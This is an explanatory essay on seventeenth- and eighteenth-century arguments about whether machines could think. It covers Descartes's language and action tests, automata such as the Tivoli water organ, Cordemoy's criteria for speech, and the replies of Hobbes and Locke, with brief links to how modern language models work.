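# Early-modern debates over whether machines could think, and their echoes in current AI disputes

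## What did people of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries mean by a machine and by thinking?

In the early-modern debate over thinking machines, European philosophers, physicians and engineers disputed whether a thing with only material parts could reason, or speak and understand what it said. The best-known argument dates from 1637, when the French philosopher René Descartes argued in *Discourse on the Method* that no machine could hold a conversation or cope with every situation as a person can. Other philosophers contested this for the next two centuries. Over the same period, exhibitors drew crowds with automata, which are machines that move by themselves once started, especially ones that imitate a person or an animal. The exhibitors controlled what the public could see of these machines. Some were genuine, some were partly fake, and a few had a person inside. The old arguments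 are topical again because AI systems now hold conversations, and people disagree about whether the systems understand anything and whether to believe their makers' claims about them.

Neither "machine" nor "thinking" meant quite what it means today. In *More than Machines*, a review of Jessica Riskin's history *The Restless Clock*, the historian Steven Shapin (2016) thought the book's greatest contribution was to ask what people in the past took machines to be, because any claim that a person is or isn't like a machine depends on the answer. For a reader in 1637, a machine was a clock, a mill, a pump, a church organ or a fountain with moving statues. It ran on falling weights, springs, wind or water, and it did one job or a few.

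### Souls and water pipes

Most educated Europeans of the time explained life in terms of souls. Hatfield's *Animals* describes the scheme, which Aristotle originated and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas developed. Plants have a vegetative soul, responsible for feeding, growth and reproduction. Animals have a sensitive soul, which has these powers as well as sensation and movement. Only human beings have a rational soul, which includes the lower powers and adds understanding and free will. Aquinas held that the souls of plants and animals work only through bodily organs and so die with the body, whereas reason operates without an organ of its own and can survive death. "Soul" was therefore as much a biological term as a religious one.

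The mechanical philosophy was an attempt to explain nature without such souls. Mechanists explained living things by the shape, arrangement and motion of their material parts. In *Treatise on the Human Being*, which he wrote in the early 1630s but held back from publication, Descartes asked the reader to imagine a body that is nothing but a statue or machine of earth, which God has made as like ours as possible. In this body, the heart heats the blood, and the liveliest parts of the blood rise to the brain and become "animal spirits", a sort of very fine wind which, despite the name, is entirely material. The spirits pass from the cavities of the brain through pores into the nerves, and when they reach a muscle they change its shape and so move the limb. Thin threads also run through each nerve to the brain. When an object disturbs a sense organ, the threads tug open particular pores, spirits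 flow out through them, and the body moves without anyone deciding to move it.

Descartes modelled the body on the machines in the royal gardens, where the force of water was enough to move statues and even make them play instruments or utter words. In his comparison, the nerves correspond to the pipes, the muscles and tendons to the engines and springs, the animal spirits to the water, and the heart to its source. Objects that strike the senses are like visitors who step on a flagstone without knowing what it does. Their step makes a statue of Diana bathing hide in the reeds, and if they go after her, a Neptune comes forward and threatens them with his trident.

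Descartes had probably seen automata himself. According to History Today's *God's Machines*, he lived for a while as a young man at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, outside Paris, where two Italian engineers, the Francini brothers, had filled the king's gardens with water-driven automata. Riskin's *Machines in the Garden* draws on visitors' accounts, which mention a Neptune with a streaming blue beard and blacksmiths who hammered at an anvil and then drenched the audience.

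Descartes wrote that when a rational soul is present in the bodily machine, it sits in the brain like the fountain-keeper at the pit where all the pipes meet, and can start, stop or redirect the flow. The body's other actions follow from the "disposition of its organs", his phrase for the fixed arrangement of parts that makes a machine do a particular thing, just as a clock's movements follow from its counterweights and wheels. He thought even a soulless machine could have a memory, in the form of traces on the brain, that would enable it to imitate people's movements.

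### What was left for the soul

Descartes used the word "thought" broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applied it to everything within us of which we are immediately conscious. This included understanding, willing, doubting, imagining and sense perception. Scholars disagree about whether he saw consciousness as the essence of thought or only a mark of it. On either reading, a machine that did sums without being aware of them would not have been thinking in his sense, however good its answers.

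Descartes was a dualist, meaning he believed that mind and body are two different kinds of thing. On his account, matter has length, breadth and depth and cannot think, while mind thinks and takes up no space. One of his arguments, in the *Discourse*, was that he could pretend that he had no body but could not pretend that he did not exist, because doubting showed that he did. He concluded that he was a thing whose whole nature is to think, and which needs no body to exist.

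This argument doesn't work, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. The Joker, face to face with Batman, cannot doubt that Batman exists. He can doubt that Bruce Wayne exists, since for all he knows his henchmen have killed Wayne, even though Wayne and Batman are the same man. What someone can doubt depends on what he knows, so a thinker who can doubt that matter exists may still be a complicated piece of matter. Descartes offered other arguments later, in his *Meditations*. He also thought the union of soul and body was closer than the image of the fountain-keeper suggests. He wrote that the soul is not lodged in the body merely like a pilot in a ship, because it has sensations and appetites through the body.

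A materialist holds that thought, too, belongs to matter and needs no separate soul. Hatfield traces this ancient view from Epicurus and Lucretius, who taught that minds consist of very fine atoms, to Descartes's English contemporary Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that sensation is only matter acting on matter, that all thought consists of images, and that human beings can reason because language gives them symbols to think with. A mechanist did not have to be a materialist. Descartes was a thorough mechanist about the body, but he thought materialism about the mind was false.

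The doctrine that animals are machines follows from the view that the rational soul is the only soul. On that view, a creature without reason has no soul, and its organs must account for everything it does. Descartes claimed that we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape. He thought we could recognize a machine in human form, however, by its speech and by its actions. He also warned, on religious grounds, that people who believe animal souls are like ours will conclude that they have no more to hope for or fear after death than flies and ants.

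On the usual reading of Descartes, animals are machines that cannot think, and because feeling is a kind of thinking, they cannot feel pain either. Hatfield quotes a 1640 letter in which Descartes told his friend Marin Mersenne that animals make the movements that accompany pain in us, but have no pain "in the strict sense". Hatfield concedes that this notorious view looks ludicrous outside Descartes's larger scheme, and some scholars deny that Descartes held it. Followers of Aristotle had no reason to tie feeling to thinking, since they believed that a dog could feel without being able to reason.

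### What the machines could do

By 1637 Europeans had lived with moving figures for centuries. Riskin describes the rooster on the fourteenth-century clock of Strasbourg Cathedral, which flapped its wings and crowed on the hour, and a sixteen-inch monk of iron and wood from about 1560, which still exists. A spring under the monk's habit makes it walk, turn its head, beat its breast and kiss a cross. Riskin argues that people who grew up around such things didn't think of machinery as dull or rote. They associated it with liveliness and with practical jokes, many of which soaked guests with water. In her view, the idea of the machine as mindless came later and was narrower. Her evidence comes from diaries, travel books and household accounts, which record people's amusement better than their beliefs about matter. It is still a good reason not to assume that "machine" was a contemptuous word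 in this period. Descartes called the animal body a machine made by God, far better arranged than anything people could build.

Speech was harder to mechanize, and legends described talking heads far beyond what engineers could build. *Renaissance Fun* (Steadman, 2021) collects the stories. Gerbert, the scholar who became pope in 999, supposedly had a metal head that answered yes or no to questions, and the English friar Roger Bacon a brass one. The theologian Albertus Magnus was said to have worked on the most famous head for thirty years before his pupil Thomas Aquinas smashed it. In some versions, Aquinas did so because he could no longer bear its chatter. Riskin, in *You Are My Friend*, finds that the tale apparently originated with a fifteenth-century commentator, long after Albertus had died.

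In 1625 the French physician and librarian Gabriel Naudé set out to debunk the Albertus story and coined the word "android", from Greek roots meaning "manlike". He argued that the statue could not have spoken because it had no muscles, lungs or epiglottis. Martín del Río, a Spanish writer on magic from the same era, held that speech required breath and working organs, but also "some discursive ability in the speaker". Descartes would rest his case against talking machines on this discursive ability, since he readily accepted that a machine could utter words. The English diarist John Evelyn did encounter a talking statue in Rome in 1644, a satyr with a startlingly human voice. Steadman concludes that someone was speaking through a tube, which he admits is the most banal explanation.

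For carrying out a long series of actions, engineers had the pinned cylinder, which survives in the musical box. The water organ at the Villa d'Este in Tivoli, near Rome, had a large one. Steadman reconstructs it from sixteenth-century descriptions: a drum of sheet iron about a metre and a half across and a metre wide, with levers resting on it, one for each of 22 pipes. Water pouring into a sealed chamber kept the air there under pressure. One turn of the drum went like this:

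1. A falling stream drives a waterwheel, and the wheel slowly turns the drum.
2. A pin on the drum comes round to a lever and lifts it.
3. The lever pulls a cone-shaped plug out of its hole. Air rushes from the chamber into one pipe, and the pipe sounds.
4. The pin moves on, the lever drops, the plug closes the hole and the note stops. Where the maker has fixed a long fin in place of a pin, the lever stays up and the note lasts.
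5. Other pins reach other levers, each at its own moment, until the drum has gone all the way round. Then the opening pin arrives again and the tune starts over.

A pin's position across the drum's width determines which pipe sounds, and its position around the circumference determines when. The French essayist Montaigne, who heard the organ in 1580 or 1581, remarked that it always played the same thing. Riskin quotes Evelyn's later description of a way to change the tune. The maker divides the drum into 24 measures of eight spaces each, which gives 192 moments in a turn, and bores a hole at every point. He sets new tunes with loose pins, which he keeps in a drawer like a printer's box of type. The same levers could also pull wires and move figures.

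So a machine of the mid-seventeenth century could change its behaviour without being rebuilt. But somebody had to set every pin beforehand, and nothing a listener said or did would alter the next note. The garden Diana did react to visitors, but only in the one way its pipes allowed.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, gets its behaviour differently. It is a very large mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. Its developers run it on an enormous quantity of text. At each point, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the word that came next more probable. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers. To reply to a question, the model computes probabilities for the next word, the program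 picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The model learns its behaviour from examples, without anyone setting a pin for a particular reply. Each new word depends on the text the model has been given, which may include sentences no one has written before. The model still somewhat resembles the cylinder, since its numbers ordinarily stay fixed while it answers and a physical machine carries out every step.

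### Dates

- **1637:** Descartes publishes the *Discourse*.
- **1650:** The Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher publishes what Riskin identifies as the earliest systematic account of the pinned cylinder.
- **1664:** Descartes's *Treatise* appears in French, fourteen years after his death.
- **1738:** Jacques Vaucanson exhibits a mechanical flute player in Paris.
- **1747:** The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie publishes *Man a Machine*, a materialist account of the mind.
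- **1769:** Wolfgang von Kempelen builds a chess-playing "Turk" for the court in Vienna, with a human player hidden inside.
- **1778:** The abbé Mical presents a pair of talking heads to the Paris Academy of Sciences.
- **1791:** Kempelen publishes a description of his speaking machine, which, as Riskin notes, had no one inside and worked only moderately well.
- **1854:** A fire in Philadelphia destroys the chess player.
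- **1857:** Silas Weir Mitchell, the son of its last owner, publishes an account of how it worked.

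## What did Descartes say no machine could do?

Descartes raised the question of thinking machines while discussing anatomy in Part V of the *Discourse*. There he summarized what he believed he could explain in a human body without a soul, including digestion, sleep, dreams, and even the way the "fantasy" makes new ideas out of old ones. Such a body could move in as many ways as ours does when the will isn't guiding it. He then imagined machines built on the same pattern. He argued that a mechanical ape could pass for a real one, but that two "most certain tests" would expose a machine in human shape, however well it copied our actions.

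Many writers now use the philosopher Keith Gunderson's names for these tests, the language test and the action test. A thing passes the language test if it can respond to the meaning of whatever people say to it. It passes the action test if it can act suitably in all the situations of life. Descartes spent a few sentences on each test and left out steps that the reader has to supply.

### The language test

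Descartes allowed talking machines a good deal. He could easily conceive of one that utters words, and even of one whose words fit what someone does to it. Touch it in one place and it asks what you want. Touch it in another and it cries out that you are hurting it. What he could not conceive was a machine that arranged its words in varied ways, so as to answer the sense of everything people said in front of it. Even the dullest human beings can do that. With the missing steps put back, the argument runs like this:

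1. A machine utters words only when something changes the state of its organs, as a touch does.
2. For each reply, the maker must give the organs an arrangement that produces it.
3. There is no practical limit to what people may say to the machine, and whether a reply is suitable depends on what they mean.
4. No maker can provide an arrangement for every remark.
5. Even the dullest person can reply suitably to whatever others say.
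6. So a thing in human form that cannot do this is a machine.

The philosopher Gerald Massey, in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, separates a loose version of the test from a critical one. In the loose version, machines could never put words together as we do to declare our thoughts. This is little help to an observer, who cannot see whether there is a thought behind the words. In the critical version, the observer checks whether the subject can respond aptly to anything that anyone might say in its presence. The word "anything" matters because Descartes had already granted that machines could respond aptly to a few things.

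Descartes's language test assumes that a machine would need a separate arrangement for each reply. He gives the reason only when he discusses the action test, so the language test depends on that discussion.

### The action test

This test also begins with a concession. Machines might do many things as well as we do, or better. They would still fail at others, and by failing they would show that they acted from the disposition of their organs and not from knowledge. Descartes reasoned roughly as follows:

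1. Organs need a particular disposition for each particular action.
2. Life puts people in a practically endless variety of situations, which call for different actions.
3. A machine that coped with all of them would need a matching variety of dispositions.
4. It is "morally impossible" for one machine to contain so many.
5. Reason is a "universal instrument", which serves in every situation.
6. So a machine will sooner or later fail where a person's reason would have found something suitable to do.

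Descartes called reason a "universal instrument". An ordinary instrument has a fixed use, such as a key that opens one lock or a fountain pipe that moves one statue. Reason, as Descartes saw it, has no fixed use, and the same capacity serves to find a lost path or settle a quarrel. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, a study of Descartes's view that animals are machines without consciousness, explains the phrase in terms of adaptability. Reason lets us fit an indefinite variety of means to an indefinite variety of ends, including in situations that are new to us. "Universal" cannot mean infallible, because people who reason also make mistakes.

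Descartes's phrase "universal instrument" describes what reason does but not how it does it. González (2019), in *Classical AI linguistic understanding and the insoluble Cartesian problem*, quotes Descartes's statement in the *Meditations* that the mind has no parts and is "utterly indivisible". Because he held that view, Descartes could not explain reason by the working of its parts, as he would explain a clock.

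The claim about organs is even more open to objection. It is true of the garden Diana, which had pipes for one trick, but much less true of the water organ at Tivoli, where the same pipes would play a different tune if someone moved the pins. Descartes knew that a bodily part could serve more than one purpose. In his replies to critics of the *Meditations*, in a passage that Newman quotes, he wrote that the animal spirits are "adapted with equal facility to a great variety of actions". If the same spirits and nerves can serve many actions, we cannot work out how many things the body can do by counting its organs. Descartes needed a further reason to think that the combinations would run out.

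### How impossible is "morally impossible"?

"Moral" here refers to the conduct of life, not to right and wrong. Something is morally certain if it is certain enough to act on, and morally impossible if no sensible person would take the possibility into account. In the modern translation that González uses, the phrase is "for all practical purposes impossible".

Near the end of *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes illustrated moral certainty with a cipher. Someone receives a message that makes no sense as written. He guesses that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, and this gives him good Latin words. He cannot strictly rule out that the writer used another key and meant something else, but if the message is long, it is hardly credible that the wrong key would produce sense throughout. Even so, Descartes wrote in the same discussion, quoted by Newman, that morally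 certain things may be uncertain "in relation to the absolute power of God".

Descartes therefore did not think a talking machine was a contradiction in terms, the way a square circle is. In a letter of 1638, in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013), he allowed that a machine might answer a question by luck. He imagined a man who has grown up among people and home-made automata and has never seen an animal. The automata walk, eat, breathe and cry out when someone hits them, and at times the man can't tell them from people. But he has learned that they never answer questions, "except by chance", and that they fail at many things more disastrously than the greatest fools.

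Descartes also allowed that God might be able to make a machine do more than he estimated. Massey adds in his translation that the human-like machines are "God-made", as the statue in the *Treatise* was. If so, Descartes was estimating what any arrangement of matter in the shape of a human body could do, not just what seventeenth-century clockmakers could build.

His other reason for denying thought to machines made no such allowance. As a dualist, he held that matter cannot think at all. González distinguishes this argument from the one about speech, which he calls empirical. Building a machine that could converse would refute Descartes's estimate of what machines can do, but it would not show that the machine thought.

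### Counting the replies

Descartes gave no figures, but a rough calculation gives an idea of how many replies a machine's maker would have to prepare. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000^10, or 10^30, different ten-word strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if even one in 10^18 makes sense, there are still 10^12, or a trillion, sensible remarks. A maker who prepared one reply a second would need about 32,000 years to answer them all.

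The number of replies to prepare grows further because a good reply often depends on the previous remark. "Why did she do that?" has no suitable answer until we know who she is and what she did. Two remarks in a row can occur in 10^12 × 10^12 = 10^24 combinations. Preparing a reply to each, at one a second, would take more than two million times the present age of the universe. A third remark brings the number to 10^36. A list of prepared replies therefore could not work, whether stored on a drum or on a computer's disks.

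The figure of one in 10^18 is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If sensible remarks are a thousand times rarer, there are still a billion of them, and a sequence of four again has 10^36 possible combinations.

This calculation rules out a list of stored replies, but not a machine that works its replies out. Eighty pins, each either in or out, can form about 10^24 different patterns, so even a small drum has enough dispositions. The hard part is to get from a remark to the right pattern without having stored the answer. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal solved this problem for arithmetic in the 1640s, within a few years of the *Discourse*, by building adding machines from a row of numbered wheels. Each wheel moves its neighbour on by one when it passes nine. Seven such wheels can add any two numbers of up to six digits. There are 10^12 pairs of such numbers,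 as many as there are sensible remarks in the example, and the maker need not prepare a result for any of them.

So the rule of "one disposition for each action" does not hold for all machines. To defend the language test, Descartes would have had to show that replying to the meaning of a remark, unlike adding, follows no procedure that material parts could carry out. He did not try to show this; he reported only that he could not conceive of a machine that replied this way. That was understandable in 1637, but it is weak evidence about what machines could ever do.

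### Why the clock's skill doesn't count

Many animals and machines outdo people at something. Montaigne had taken the skill of animals as a sign of reason. Newman quotes his rule that "we must infer from like results like faculties", and from richer results, richer faculties. Descartes drew the opposite conclusion. If doing better than us at a task proved that a creature had a mind, he argued, it would have more mind than any of us and should beat us at everything. Since it fails completely at most things, its one skill must come from the arrangement of its parts, just as a clock made only of wheels and weights tells the time more accurately than we can with all our intelligence.

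Massey treats this passage as the critical version of the action test, in which the evidence is great skill at some tasks and none at others. Descartes gave examples of this kind in a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle. He compared the swallows that arrive in spring to clocks. He also noted that dogs and cats scratch the earth as if to bury their excrement but hardly ever bury it, and he concluded that they act by instinct without thinking.

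Newman adds a better example, the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside as food for her young. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inspecting, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. In one trial she did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. Newman argues by reduction to absurdity. If the wasp's apparent forethought came from reason, which is adaptable, she would also cope with a small change of circumstance. She doesn't, so Newman concludes that her behaviour does not come from reason.

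The argument from uneven skill works well for the wasp because the wasp's failure concerns the goal it seems to be pursuing. It is weaker when the failure is unrelated to the animal's goal. Human experts have uneven skills too, and a superb violinist may be hopeless with money. Descartes would have replied that the violinist manages something in every area of life, while animals show no ingenuity "at all" outside their specialities. That is an exaggeration for dogs and apes. Uneven skill is evidence against reason only to the extent that it is extreme, and Descartes did not say how extreme it must be.

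### Magpies, parrots and people born deaf

Descartes argued that animals don't fail the language test because they lack the right organs, since speech organs are neither sufficient nor necessary for language. Magpies and parrots can utter words as we do, yet they cannot speak in a way that shows they understand what they say. People born deaf who do not speak lack the use of the organs that others speak with, but they invent signs themselves, and those who spend time with them learn the signs and understand their thoughts.

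In the letter to Newcastle, Descartes explained more exactly what counts as speech. The only outward actions that could show an observer that a body contains a thinking soul meet three conditions:

- **They are words or other signs.** This lets in deaf people who sign.
- **They concern the topics that come up.** This keeps out parrots. It lets in people who are mad, because their talk is about something even when it doesn't follow reason.
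- **They do not express a passion.** This keeps out cries of joy and pain, and also whatever an animal does because someone has trained it.

The condition about passions excludes the magpie, which seems to satisfy the others. A magpie taught to greet her mistress says the right word at the right moment. According to Descartes, she learned it because she always got a titbit for it, so the word expresses her wish to eat. He said that the tricks of dogs, horses and monkeys likewise express fear, hope or joy. In his account, the magpie's greeting works like the cry of the machine that someone has touched. It is tied to one state of the body and can be apt without any thought behind it.

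In 1649 Descartes wrote to the English philosopher Henry More that no animal had ever been known to use "real speech", by which he meant speech that expresses thought alone and not natural impulse. He claimed that all human beings use it, even if they have no tongue. He can't have known this of everyone, and some people with severe disabilities are an obvious exception. But he was right that people can use language without a voice, so his test didn't require one. An animal or machine that answered in writing or by gesture could pass.

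### Cordemoy's stricter conditions

The French lawyer and philosopher Géraud de Cordemoy wrote a whole book on speech, published in English as *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech, Conformable to the Cartesian Principles* (1668). A notice in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, *An Account of Some Books* (1668), described his subject as "the means of knowing others, which is Speech". Cordemoy began by doubting whether the bodies around him that looked like his own had souls, a doubt that Descartes had not pursued in the *Discourse*. He resolved not to believe that they did until he had excluded every other explanation.

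Most of what other people did failed to convince Cordemoy that they could think. Eating, sleeping, and moving away from cold or danger could all result from how their organs were arranged. Words alone did not persuade him either, and here he was more precise than Descartes. He allowed that an engine might pronounce words, but if its pipes opened in a settled order, the words would always come in the same order. Such an engine would work much like the pinned cylinder. The people around him, however, almost never repeated the same sequence. He thought parrots imitated human beings even less well than echoes do, since an echo at least returns what someone has just said.

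He was more impressed that he could make agreements with other people about signs. When he agreed with some of them to give a word a different meaning, only they seemed to understand him afterwards. This is a clever test because replies prepared before the conversation would fail it, since the machine's maker could not have known what the word would mean.

Cordemoy set four conditions that another body's signs must meet before he would conclude that it thinks. The signs must have nothing to do with the body's present state or self-preservation, and they must agree with the signs he uses to express his own thoughts. They must also give him new ideas about a matter already in his mind, and they must be closely connected with his own signs throughout the exchange. He said that he had made "many a thousand" such trials and could no longer doubt that other people think. He even counted some people's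 attempts to deceive him as evidence of thought.

Cordemoy's demand for new ideas goes beyond anything in the *Discourse*. A machine could get a long way with a few phrases like "How interesting, do go on", which suit a great many remarks, but it would tell Cordemoy nothing new. His rule about self-preservation seems too strict by comparison. It excludes "I'm hungry", which people say all the time and mean. He accepted this because he wanted signs that a body without a soul could not produce.

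### What do the tests measure?

Modern readers disagree about what Descartes meant his action test to detect. On the traditional reading, it tests whether a thing acts on principles it grasps, which fits his contrast between acting from knowledge and acting from the disposition of organs. Other readers take it as a test of common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets someone carry a full bowl of soup around a sleeping dog without having been taught how. This reading better explains why Descartes thought the dullest people would pass, and why he compared the failures of automata to those of fools rather than those of bad philosophers. It also makes the action test harder than a conversation, because the machine must handle everyday situations and not only talk about them.

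The linguist Noam Chomsky was more interested in the language test. *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024) traces how he drew on Descartes and Cordemoy for his account of what he calls the creative aspect of language use. On this account, ordinary speech is at once free of stimulus, unbounded and appropriate. It is free of stimulus because the surroundings may prompt a remark but don't cause it. A person looking at a red chair may say "red", or "my aunt had one of those", or nothing. It is unbounded because speakers can combine a finite stock of words into an unlimited number of sentences. It is appropriate because other people recognize that it fits the occasion and could have had similar thoughts themselves.

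Chomsky had argued for speech's freedom from stimulus control in 1959, against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a set of responses to stimuli. Chomsky objected that we don't know what the stimulus was until the person has spoken. If someone looking at a red chair says "red", the theorist says the stimulus was the chair's colour, and if they say "chair", its shape. A stimulus identified only afterwards can't be used to predict what someone will say.

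A machine can easily have some of these features without the others. One that strings words together at random can produce endless output without any stimulus, but the output is nonsense. Descartes's touch-sensitive machine responds appropriately, but only to being touched.

Carchidi also explains how Chomsky divided the problem. In the 1930s the mathematicians Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post worked out how a finite system can generate infinitely many expressions, so unboundedness was no longer a mystery and linguists could study the system that makes it possible. Chomsky thought that how a speaker comes to choose a particular sentence on a particular occasion was still a mystery, and perhaps always would be. This differs considerably from the *Discourse*, where Descartes's explicit reason why machines would fail was that they would have too few dispositions. The mathematicians had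 removed that part of the problem, and Chomsky rests the difference between people and machines on freedom and fitness instead.

That makes the difference harder to overcome with better engineering and harder to observe. Someone reading a transcript can tell that the remarks were varied and apt, but not whether the circumstances caused them or merely prompted them. Carchidi notes that Chomsky, unlike Descartes, does not use these features as a test for other minds. Carchidi argues that language models don't reproduce the creative use of language, and a good conversation with one would not be enough to prove him wrong.

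### Does failure prove that there is no mind?

In the *Discourse*, Descartes wrote that animals' failure to speak proved they have no reason at all, not merely less than we have. He argued that speaking takes very little reason, since even the dullest people can do it. Individual animals also differ in ability, just as people do, so if apes had a smaller share of our reason, the most gifted ape should speak at least as well as the most backward child. Because none does, he concluded that the souls of animals must be wholly different in nature from ours.

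The weak point is the assumption that speech needs only a little of some general ability. If language depends on a special faculty that only humans have, as Chomsky holds, then an animal could lack that faculty and still think in other ways. The dull child would outdo the clever ape at language because only the child has the faculty, just as bats outdo people at echolocation.

Descartes was more cautious in his 1649 letter to Henry More. He still held that nobody can prove that animals think, but he now added that nobody can prove that they don't, because the human mind "doesn't reach into their hearts". He argued only from probability. The man in the 1638 letter reasons similarly. When he meets animals, he sees them fail in the two respects in which his automata always failed, and he takes them for better automata made by nature. His conclusion is reasonable given what he has seen. But the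 only things he has seen fail are machines, and all the people he has met passed, so he has had no chance to learn whether something could fail and still have a mind.

Human babies can't answer questions, but most people think they have minds before they learn to speak. The philosopher Howard Sankey raises the same problem about attempts to teach apes language. If an ape that learned a language already had a mind, its earlier failure to use language didn't show that it lacked one. If learning the language gave it a mind, someone would have to explain how it managed to learn without one.

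Newman distinguishes between inferring that a particular behaviour did not come from reason and inferring that the creature has no reason. He thinks Descartes is best read as making only the first inference, which these objections do not refute. He also points out that the tester must not ask for anything that the creature's anatomy rules out. Within those limits, the wasp's forty inspections are good evidence that her inspecting does not come from reason, but they leave open whether reason guides anything else she does.

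### Would success prove that there is one?

Newman argues that Descartes's tests can expose apparently reasoned behaviour as mechanical, but can't certify that any behaviour is the product of reason. He lists Chomsky among the many commentators who think Descartes did mean the tests to identify reason, on the grounds that if no machine can pass them, whatever passes is not a mere machine. Newman bases his reading on Descartes's view that the same movement may have either a mechanical or a rational cause. The last domino in a row falls in the same way whether a lever or a person's hand tipped the first. Some machines might be so intricate that no human tester would ever detect that they were machines.

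This reading is hard to square with Descartes's letters, though it would make him a more careful thinker and suits his remarks about chance and the power of God. He told More that speech is "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body", and a sign of thought is something from which we may infer thought. He told Newcastle that signs of the right kind could show an observer that a human body is more than a self-moving machine. Cordemoy, who thought he was following Descartes's principles, wrote that if other bodies used speech as he did, he would have "infallible reason" to believe that they had souls. The letters support the majority of commentators. Descartes did use speech as positive evidence of a mind, though that evidence can be no stronger than the claim that machines cannot speak, which he called morally certain at best.

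The language test is also limited in practice, because it covers replies to anything anyone might say, while a tester hears only a few hundred and has to guess at the rest. A long run of apt answers to unexpected remarks makes it hard to believe that a machine is using a prepared list, much as a long stretch of good Latin makes it hard to believe that a cipher was decoded with the wrong key. It doesn't count in the same way against a machine that works out its answers by some procedure, because such a machine would give apt answers for as long as anyone kept asking.

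If someone had built such a machine and it never failed, Descartes could have admitted that matter can think and given up his dualism, or he could have denied that speech is a sure sign of thought. González in effect takes the second option. He argues that understanding a sentence means being aware of its meaning from a first-person point of view, which no set of mechanical steps can supply. On his view, a machine that replied well would only be imitating someone who understood. But nobody has a first-person view of anyone else's understanding, so if apt replies are no longer sufficient evidence of it, Cordemoy's doubt about the people around him returns.

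## How did mechanists and materialists answer Descartes?

Descartes's case against thinking machines rested on several claims that an opponent could attack separately. He held that reason has no parts, that matter cannot think, that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements of parts to cope with ordinary life, and that speech marks a difference in kind between people and animals. Thomas Hobbes attacked the claim about reason within four years of the *Discourse*. The English philosopher John Locke doubted that anyone could know what matter cannot do, and the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought Descartes had underrated machines. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie wanted to eliminate the separate soul and paid particular attention to speech.

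### Reasoning as arithmetic

In 1641 Descartes published the *Meditations* with his replies to several sets of objections, the third of which was by Hobbes. Toyooka (2019), in *Les divergences entre Descartes et Hobbes dans les troisièmes Objections et Réponses*, explains that Hobbes criticized Descartes for identifying the thinking subject with its thought. Hobbes agreed that whoever thinks must exist. But Descartes also concluded that he was a mind, and Hobbes answered that one might as well argue from "I am walking" to "I am a walk". He suggested that the thing that thinks may be a body, just as the thing that walks is. Descartes replied that "thought" can mean the thing that thinks as well as the activity, while "walk" means only the activity. That distinction was reasonable, but it left open whether the thing that thinks is a body, a question Descartes claimed to settle only later in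 the book.

Hobbes also suggested how a body might reason. He argued that if reasoning is only the joining of names by the word "is", then it depends on names, names depend on the imagination, and the imagination depends on motions in the bodily organs. The mind may therefore be nothing more than motion in parts of a living body. Hobbes later described imagination as "decaying sense". In his account, an object sets parts of the body moving, and changes in the body gradually weaken that motion, which is why people forget many of the streets of a city they have visited.

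In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but Reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. Logicians add two names to make a statement, two statements to make a syllogism, and many syllogisms to make a proof. Lawyers add laws and facts to find out who is in the right. In *De Corpore* (1655; in the first volume of *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*), he gave an example of reasoning without words. A man sees something far off and has the idea of a body. As he gets nearer, he sees it move and adds the idea "animated". Nearer still, he hears its voice and notices other signs of a rational mind, and he adds "rational". Together these make the idea of a man. In the same way, four sides, equal sides and right angles add up to the idea of a square.

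If Hobbes was right, reason could be a universal instrument and still consist of a few operations. The same operations would serve for geometry, law and politics, just as the same wheels in Pascal's adding machine serve for any two numbers. Hobbes did not propose a machine for adding names, but in the introduction to *Leviathan* he asked why we shouldn't say that automata have an artificial life.

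Descartes answered the part about names by arguing that a Frenchman and a German can reason about the same things in different words, so they must be joining the things the words mean. This counts more against the account in *Leviathan* than the one in *De Corpore*, where people can add up ideas in silence. The example of the approaching man has a worse problem. The hard step comes before the observer joins the three ideas, when he gets from the sound of a voice to the idea "rational", and Hobbes did not say what additions would take him there. A machine that could add names would still need some way of attaching them to the right things.

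Hobbes also listed "immaterial substances" with round quadrangles as meaningless terms, which would make Descartes's soul nonsensical rather than merely doubtful. This argument depends on his assumption that every substance is a body, which Descartes denied.

### Could God make matter think?

Locke argued more modestly in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that, for all we know, God may have given "some systems of matter, fitly disposed, a power to perceive and think". He thought it more probable that the soul is immaterial, and he denied that matter could ever have produced thought by itself. But he rejected Descartes's premise that matter cannot think, because he thought we don't know the nature of matter well enough to rule it out. He found it about as hard to understand how God could attach a thinking soul to a body as how God could make the body think.

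Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, objected to Locke's suggestion that matter might think, and the two men argued in print until Stillingfleet's death in 1699. Stillingfleet said that if matter might think, nobody could prove from his own thinking that he had a spiritual substance, which would weaken the case for the soul's immortality. He also complained that Locke was confusing the natures of two different substances. Locke replied that belief in a future life rested on God's promise and didn't need a philosophical proof. He added that God had already given matter powers that do not follow from its being solid and extended, such as growth in a peach tree and feeling in an elephant. Newton had shown that bodies attract one another, though nobody could explain how, so if the lack of an explanation ruled out thinking matter, it would rule out gravity too.

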